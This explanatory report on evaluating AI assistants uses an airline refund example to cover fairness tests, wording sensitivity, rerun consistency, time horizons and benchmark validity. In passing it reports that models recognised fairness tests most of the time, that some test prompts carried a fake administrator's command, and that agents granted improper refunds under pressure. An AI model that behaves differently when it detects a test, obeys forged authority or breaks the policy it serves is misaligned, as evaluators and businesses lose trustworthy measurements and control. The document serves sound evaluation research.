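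### Counterfactual tests for unfair decisions

The second relation in the airline's table, that a change of name must not change the refund, also tests for unfair treatment. A counterfactual test changes one personal attribute, such as gender, age or ethnic background, and checks whether the decision changes. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change. The airline's policy bases the refund on the ticket type and the time of cancellation, so any flip caused by a name is an error under that policy.

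Editing only the gender field may not be enough. IMDA warns that other details can reveal the attribute. In Singapore, for example, "completed National Service" suggests that a job applicant is male and Singaporean. In the airline example, a title such as "Mrs" or an email address can reveal the attribute the tester meant to change. IMDA also recommends reading the model's explanations, because the reasoning can become stereotyped even when the decision stays the same.

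Parity testing, IMDA's term for comparing outcomes across groups, is a different kind of test. The airline would take many cases from, say, men and women and compare how often the assistant wrongly refused each group a refund. This requires enough cases from each group, and verified answers to identify the wrongful refusals. Some comparisons use only the rates of favourable decisions. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a group's rate that is below 80% of the reference group's may indicate bias and should be investigated.

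The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose swapping a man's name for a woman's changes the decision in 20 of 100 cases, ten in each direction. Men and women then get refunds equally often, so comparing the groups shows no difference, but in 20 cases the refund depends on the customer's name. Conversely, if the assistant misreads phone bookings, and older customers book by phone more often, older customers will suffer more errors even though changing a customer's age never changes a decision.

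Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found the first kind of instability. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The factual sentences varied little, but the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied more. In a simulated hiring process, these differences made decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group, so an ordinary comparison of groups might miss them.

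A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some decisions would change even if the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice with the same name and attributed only the additional variation to the name. If swapping names flips 6% of the airline's refund decisions and rerunning them unchanged flips 5%, the names explain about one percentage point. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) adds two other controls, swapping names within a single demographic group and changing the résumé's formatting, to show how much a system reacts to any edit.

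Without such controls, a high flip rate is hard to interpret. In *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. That figure alone doesn't separate the effect of the patient's background from the effect of any added text. A patient's age or sex may also change the correct answer.

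Irrelevant details other than personal attributes can also affect a decision. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that demographic changes altered 2.2% of decisions across ten fields, while irrelevant signs of authority altered 5.8%. The airline could test for this by having the same customer mention being a lawyer.

Recent models may show little bias in tests of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models job applications, loan files and emergency medical cases that were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. The result does not rule out small biases, because when the researchers added artificial biases to the medical rankings, the test reliably detected only the larger ones.

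The design of the test mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on ranking. Another part of the study found an apparent gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the two groups' names had been attached to different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

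Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them applications side by side that differed only in the applicant's race or only in a hobby, the models ranked them all equal. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Equal rankings under those conditions are weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary applicants. The researchers therefore also mixed applications of different quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each quality level. The airline can avoid the side-by-side problem by sending the two versions of a request in separate conversations.

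A clean result also applies only to the model tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 paired job applications each and found that racial bias had reversed direction between generations. If the airline's provider replaces the model, the airline has to run its name tests again.

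## How much do answers change when only the wording changes?

Researchers have tested language models with edits that should not change the answer, such as paraphrases, typing errors, new names for the people in a problem, or an irrelevant extra sentence. In 2026 tests of strong models, such edits usually lowered average accuracy by less than ten percentage points, far less than in the most striking early results. Individual answers change more often than the averages suggest, but some of those changes would have happened without any edit.

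### Early findings

Sclar and colleagues (2024) built FormatSpread, a method that varies only a prompt's layout, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, and reports the gap between the best and worst scores. The largest gap, for the 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 percentage points on a single task. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model scored higher, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work.

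Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) changed more than the wording in GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, into templates that a program can fill with new names and numbers. Each version needs its own correct answer because the numbers change. A model may do worse on the new versions because it has memorised the originals. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%.

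### Changes caused by the grader

Some of the early swings came from how researchers graded the answers. In multiple-choice tests, a common method ignores what the model writes and picks the option it gives the highest probability. For written answers, a program may look for an exact phrase and reject a correct answer that the model words differently under a new prompt.

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They graded most of the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with a language-model judge that had the answer key. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

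A judge isn't the only remedy. On a mathematics benchmark whose grading program recognised equivalent formulas, scores were already steady.

### Results from 2026

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three models on 677 pairs, each containing a GSM8K problem and an edited version of it. The edit changed the names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral 7B answered the original correctly and the edited version wrongly in 45.1% of pairs, Llama 3 8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5 7B in 28.8%. Changing the number format caused about twice as many of these errors as changing the names.

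These three models are small and old. The count also leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right, so it doesn't show how far accuracy fell. Some of the errors may come from grading, for example if a model wrote "18 dollars" and the grading program accepted only "18".

An August study by Golsefid (2026), *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Golsefid edited them in six ways that preserve the answer, at up to five levels of severity, and a seventh set of edits made the problems unanswerable. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 tests in all. For the six answer-preserving types, the table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with more weight on tests that changed more of the text:

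| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background on the topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

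The two stronger models lost less than three points to any edit except conflicting instructions. The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command, so the harsher ones are closer to red-teaming than to rewording. Of the weaker models, GPT-4o mini lost 21 points to irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini lost 25 to noise. But the problems are easy for the stronger models, which may have more trouble with rewording on questions near the limit of their ability.

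Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used harder material, including graduate-level science questions. For each type of edit, they took the version that lowered accuracy most and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points with word-level edits, such as typing errors and missing spaces, but only 0.4 with paraphrase. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points with word-level edits and 5.7 with paraphrase. Six openly available models lost between 7 and 9.4 points with word-level edits, so the commercial models were not clearly better on these.

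Step-by-step reasoning doesn't remove this sensitivity to wording. The three most damaging word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), adding typing errors to 100 GSM8K problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 70%, even though it reasoned step by step.

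Paraphrases may hurt performance less partly because language models usually write them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. An airline that tests its assistant only on machine-written paraphrases could therefore overestimate how well it will handle real customers' messages.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) covers the most recent models in these studies. Its prompts describe minor emergencies, such as a dog standing in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in, and ask which to deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 prompts, and two other models accepted 262 of the paraphrases after checking whether the meaning and constraints were intact. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13 then answered each accepted paraphrase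 four times.

The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by one to six percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test measured the models' choices rather than their correctness, and it could have missed a large effect for Jev, whose 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

Paraphrasing and layout probably affect average scores less than they used to, at least for strong models on questions with a short, definite answer. It is hard to say how much less, because the 76-point gap was an extreme case and the later figures are mostly averages on other tasks, with better grading in some studies. The evidence of improvement is weaker for typing errors. Most of these tests use single questions, whereas Rabanser and colleagues test how well agents handle rewording, and agents can fail at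 any of several steps.

### Comparing a rewording with a plain rerun

Suppose the airline's tester paraphrases 100 requests, and the assistant's refund decision changes in 8 of them. The tester then resends the 100 original requests, and 6 decisions differ from the first run. Random variation could therefore account for most of the 8 changes, and the rewording seems to add only about 2.

Even that is uncertain. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +9 percentage points. At the same rates, the tester would need about 1,250 cases to rule out a difference of zero.

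A small difference in these counts can also hide a large loss of accuracy. Suppose the assistant decides a case correctly with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. If the tester runs each wording once, the chance that one decision is right and the other wrong is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model passes a test with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, and that runs are independent. If each wording is run once, the two verdicts differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same wording can also give different verdicts, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first wording and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second. The probability for different wordings exceeds the average of these two by exactly (*p* − *q*)². If rewording cuts the success rate from 90% to 70%, verdicts differ 34% of the time between wordings, compared with an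 average of 30% between runs of the same wording. The tester would learn more by running each wording several times and comparing the success rates.

Answers can vary a lot between reruns of the same prompt. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each answered the original prompts four times. Each model changed its choice at least once on more than a third of the prompts.

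Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they could not separate the effect of their edits from the variation between runs. They estimate that the edits account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, but acknowledge that this is an upper limit.

When a question has many acceptable answers, rewording the prompt can change the answer much more than rerunning it. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search the web and recommend products. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either. Reruns of the same prompt had an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, while minor rewordings, such as "top" for "best", had an overlap of 0.29. For lists of equal length, two reruns shared 67–76% of their brands,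 and two rewordings shared 45%.

The comparison is imperfect because the reruns used different prompts from the rewordings. Some rewordings may also have called for different lists, since "recommend a CRM" could mean one product and "compare top CRMs" means several. The four authors work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI assistants recommend brands. Still, the gap is large, and more reasoning did not close it.

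Rewording can serve as a baseline for tests of unfair treatment. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so the gender swap had no clear effect of its own.

They also tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, changing gender or writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had more effect than rerunning the original prompt, but in 12 of those 14 it had no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase. The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one question, 6% of answers changed when paraphrases replaced 5% of the text, and 14% changed when they replaced 60%. The airline's name-swap test therefore needs both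 a plain rerun and a paraphrase of similar size as baselines.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 refund decisions right, and a paraphrase changes eight of the 100 decisions. If all eight go from right to wrong, accuracy falls to 72%. If four go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, accuracy stays at 80%, although four customers who would have received the right refund now don't.

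In *perturber*, Tran (2026) replaced words with others that people easily confuse. Average accuracy on science questions stayed almost the same, but about fifty answers changed on each model. Tran graded by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which involves no random draw, so the changes are unlikely to come from variation between runs. But Hua and colleagues found that this kind of grading exaggerates sensitivity to wording.

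Hua and colleagues' own study shows that answers can change even with careful grading. People graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, the verdict differed for at least one template. Hua and colleagues treat the consistent verdicts on the other 73% as evidence of stability, and the average scores were indeed steady.

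### Average or worst-case wording?

A tester who has tried several wordings can report the average score, the lowest score, or both. Cao and colleagues (2024) favour the lowest, because it shows how badly a model can do when a user happens to choose the wrong words. In their tests, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 9% with the worst prompts and 45 percentage points higher with the best.

The average is more useful to an airline that wants to compare two models or estimate how many refunds will be wrong next month. The test wordings should then resemble real messages, with typing errors about as common as they are in the chat logs. An equal mix of ten neat paraphrases wouldn't represent how the airline's customers write.

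The lowest score matters more to customers who can't easily change how they write. Someone who writes in a second language may use the same awkward phrasing every time, so the assistant's good results with other people's messages don't help them. The airline can check for this problem by reporting scores separately for groups of similar messages. The worst wording also matters when people can choose it deliberately. If one phrasing produces a full refund on a basic ticket, customers may share it and make a rare failure common.

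The airline writes the assistant's instructions itself and picks one version, so it needs the score for that version rather than either figure. The spread across other versions is a warning that a small edit may change the results. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a study of when small models are good enough for simple jobs within an agent, recommends checking several phrasings where a model's result is fragile.

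A worst score is also hard to compare between studies, because it tends to fall as the tester tries more wordings. Part of the fall can be due to chance. If ten wordings all have a true success rate of 90%, and the tester tries each on a separate set of 100 cases, the lowest score will be about 85% on average. Romanou and colleagues' figures have the same weakness where they report the most damaging of several edits. The tester should run the worst wording again on new cases before concluding that it is really worse.

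A low percentile, such as the score that 90% of wordings exceed, depends less on a single unlucky result than the lowest score does. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate such percentiles without testing every wording on every case. Jack and colleagues report that its estimates were accurate for 100 prompt templates and took about as much compute as two ordinary evaluations, but they doubt that 100 templates could cover the ways real customers phrase a request.

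## If a system succeeds once, will it succeed again?

One correct refund proves that the assistant can handle a case, and one successful attack proves that someone can fool it, but a single result is weak evidence about the next attempt. Even an assistant with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five attempts in about one of every 20 sets of five.

The only way to find out is to run the same case several times under the same conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, argues that evaluators should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

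### Why output varies even at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each text fragment. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable fragment, so in theory the same input always produces the same text.

In practice the output can still differ, because the arithmetic inside the model isn't exactly repeatable. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues, citing work from Thinking Machines Lab, write that the server may process identical requests in batches of different sizes, and that the chip may schedule their calculations differently.

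The differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, a rounding error can determine whether the assistant's next word is "refund" or "review". The model continues from what it has just written, so the two answers can become increasingly different. An agent has more chances to diverge, because each tool call affects what it reads next.

Some models don't offer temperature zero. Providers usually fix the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

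### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several runs. If each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the figure for each task and averages the results.

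Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Agent B's last figure is 0.8^5. A single run of the benchmark can't distinguish the two agents. If we know only that an agent averages 80%, its pass^5 could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

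pass@k is useful when someone can check the results and keep the best one, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a function and runs the tests on each. A refund customer gets whatever the assistant does the first time, so pass^k is the better measure for the airline. If five customers hold identical tickets, agent B treats all five correctly only a third of the time.

However, the airline could reduce agent B's failures through repetition, which wouldn't help with agent A. If it ran agent B five times on each request and took the majority decision before paying anything, the decision would be right 94% of the time, at five times the cost.

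To estimate pass^k, a tester needs at least *k* runs of each task, and preferably more. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 0.33, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. Pan and colleagues recommend publishing figures for success in all *k* runs, because average accuracy doesn't measure the chance of correct performance over repeated demands.

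### A formula for outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend directly on how often the agent succeeds. For a task with success rate *p*, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this over all *T* tasks:

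C_out = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*_t − 1)²

Agent A's success rate is either 1 or 0 on every task, so each task scores 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. Agent B's consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. That task would score 0.04, close to the minimum of 0.

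An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs, because they sometimes agree by luck. With five runs per task, agent B would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.20 instead of 0.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, measured each agent on 12 metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

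| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each type of action about equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
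| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result (1 or 0), subtracted from 1 |
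| Bounded severity | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks whose answer keys earlier researchers had verified.

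Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language-model judge checked the record for broken rules.

The robustness tests also used fault injection, making tools fail on purpose. The researchers set the probability of a fault at 20% and used failed requests, login errors and faulty tool calls. For the refund assistant, a tester might make the booking lookup time out. A good assistant would try again and then pass the customer to a person, while a bad one might treat the error as proof that no booking exists. The refund tool needs its own test, because if the payment went through and only the confirmation got lost, an assistant that simply tries again will pay twice.

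### What the study found

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can tackle a task in more ways.

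Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats. They differed much more in how well they handled paraphrased requests, although the newest models were modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a bigger problem than a reworded request. But an error message makes a tool fault easy to detect. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only some of the environment changes agents meet in practice.

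Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

The difference between the two matters to the airline. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 refunds right and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline choose which 20 cases to send to staff. An assistant that reported 95% on the cases it got right and 20% on the others would have a worse calibration score, but staff could check the doubtful cases and correct every error. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is 0.84 for the first assistant and 0.99 for the second.

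Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They left out the severity of failures because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

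That comparison depends partly on how the score is calculated. Outcome consistency, which matters most to a customer seeking a refund, makes up only a ninth of it. Robustness to faults and robustness to environment changes together make up another two ninths, and most models already score close to the maximum on both, so those scores had little room to rise. The low outcome consistency is better supported than the flat overall trend, especially because running each task five times tends to make agents look more consistent than they are.

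The study is also limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses one scaffold for each, so a different scaffold might produce a different profile. The severity results rely on a judge that can make mistakes. Temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The reasoning models kept their default settings, so their variation may include random draws that the other models' results exclude. All 15 models have since been superseded, including the newest, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

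### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy guarantees reliability only when accuracy becomes perfect, and that current agents are far from this on realistic benchmarks. They expect the gap to last because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until it closes, accuracy alone can't distinguish agents like A and B, or show how badly an agent reacts to a small change in input.

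The objection does get stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.64, but at 99% the lowest possible value is 0.96. The reply about harder benchmarks doesn't apply to the airline, because its refund policy stays as simple as it was. If a future model handles 99% of refunds correctly, measuring its consistency separately will add little. Predictability will still matter, because a 1% error rate over 10,000 chats a day means 100 mistakes, and the airline would want to know which chats to check.

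### Is consistency always desirable?

A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. An agent that can reach a result by several routes may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one that always follows the same steps. Rabanser and colleagues accept both points. They reply that users of the metrics can drop or reweight any that conflict with their purpose, and can treat consistency of actions as a diagnostic instead of a requirement.

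The refund assistant should pay the same amount on every run, but the wording of its explanation can vary as long as it stays accurate. The order of its lookups can also vary, unless an auditor has to retrace them. If evaluators weight these kinds of consistency differently, their overall reliability scores aren't comparable, which is a reason to publish the separate metrics.

The reliability a system needs also depends on whether someone reviews its output before it is used. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be a great help, because a programmer reviews its suggestions before using them. A customer-service agent's output is the final action, and Rabanser and colleagues consider the same success rate potentially unacceptable for such an agent if its failures are unpredictable.

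### How higher standards shorten the tasks a model can handle

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how raising the required success rate affects the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability. Length means the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the model takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

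METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the horizon at 50% success, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the bracket equals one quarter.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%, a factor of about eleven.

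Few businesses would accept an 80% success rate either. If we extend GPT-5's curve to 99%, the horizon drops to about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve also fits poorly at that end, since models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

Those occasional failures affect the 80% figure too. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio between the two horizons fell from eleven to about four. Requiring a higher success rate therefore clearly reduces the length of tasks a model can handle, but the size of the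 reduction is uncertain.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. A small change in the data can therefore move an 80% horizon by many minutes if it falls within this range, as GPT-5's does.

Errors in the human times matter less for the comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every task time is off by the same factor, the 50% and 80% horizons shift together and their ratio stays the same.

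Newer models' horizons are harder to measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure. If the 80% horizon is between a quarter and an eleventh of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about one and a half to four hours. That is a rough projection, though METR has found that the two horizons follow very similar trends.

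A 50% horizon could describe a model like agent A, which always solves the same half of the tasks of that length, or one like agent B, which solves each of them half the time. GPT-5 falls in between, according to METR's data. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts, or a vote among them, could help only with the mixed third.

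These horizons come from self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of model capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

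METR also expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so the airline can't use these figures to estimate its assistant's reliability. A refund that takes a human agent five minutes is far shorter than the 80% horizon of a recent model, but it isn't a software task, and an 80% success rate would mean a wrong result for one customer in five. The airline has to run its own refund cases repeatedly and decide what success rate it requires.

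## What does a benchmark score measure, and how certain is it?

Running one refund case ten times shows how dependably the assistant handles that case. The airline needs a benchmark to measure how often the assistant is right across many kinds of request. If the assistant passes 400 of the benchmark's 500 test cases, or items, it scores 80%. How closely that score matches its accuracy on real refunds depends on how the airline chose the items, whether the answer key is correct, and how much chance could have changed the score.

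### How a benchmark is built

The designers first choose a construct, the ability they want the score to measure. They collect items that call for this ability and decide how to recognise a correct output. Then they fix the prompt, the scaffold and any limits on time or computing, so that every system takes the test under the same conditions. Finally, they grade the outputs and combine the grades, usually into an average. Three benchmarks that researchers still used in 2026 differ at almost every step:

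| | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Expert knowledge of science | Software repair | Customer service under a written policy |
| Typical item | A hard multiple-choice question in biology, chemistry or physics | A reported problem in an open-source program | A simulated customer with a request, and a database of bookings or orders |
| What the system does | Picks an option | Edits the program's code | Talks to the customer and uses tools |
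| Grading | An answer key | Unit tests | A check of the final database and, in some tasks, of what the agent told the customer |

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, automated much of this work. For a benchmark on corporate finance, an expert picked a textbook, and its chapters became the topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a chain of reasoning steps from a chapter, then wrote a multiple-choice question whose answer came at the end of the chain. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps, which is easier than solving the question unaided. An expert then solved a random tenth of the questions and found no errors in the answers. In a machine-learning benchmark made the same way, 3% of the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test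 covering 57 subjects.

The corporate finance benchmark includes only hard questions because, in early trials, easier ones mostly tested recall and hardly separated one model from another. This makes the benchmark better at comparing models, but because the easier questions are missing, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model knows 60% of corporate finance.

### What an average hides

Suppose 100 of the airline's 500 items concern part-used return tickets. An assistant that gets 20% of these and 95% of the others right will score 80%, the same as a rival that gets 80% of both kinds right. But if part-used tickets make up only 5% of real requests, the first assistant will get about 91% of refunds right and the rival 80%. The airline should therefore score each kind of request separately and weight the scores by how common each kind is among real requests.

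Model rankings can also depend on the mix of items. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, re-analysed the MMLU answers of 15 models under 100 prompts. The ranking looked almost certain when they treated every answer as a separate observation. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, many models' ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. One model was clearly the best at clinical knowledge, but the models were almost equal in virology. The choice of subjects affected the ranking more than the wording of the prompts did.

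An average also counts every failure equally. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of τ-bench conversations in which simulated customers pressed an airline's agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, but such a difference would matter to an airline choosing a model.

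### Does the score measure the claimed ability?

A score is valid for a purpose if it supports the conclusion that people draw from it. In a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well designers make this case. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. They found that:

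- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were open to dispute.
- 12.3% took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
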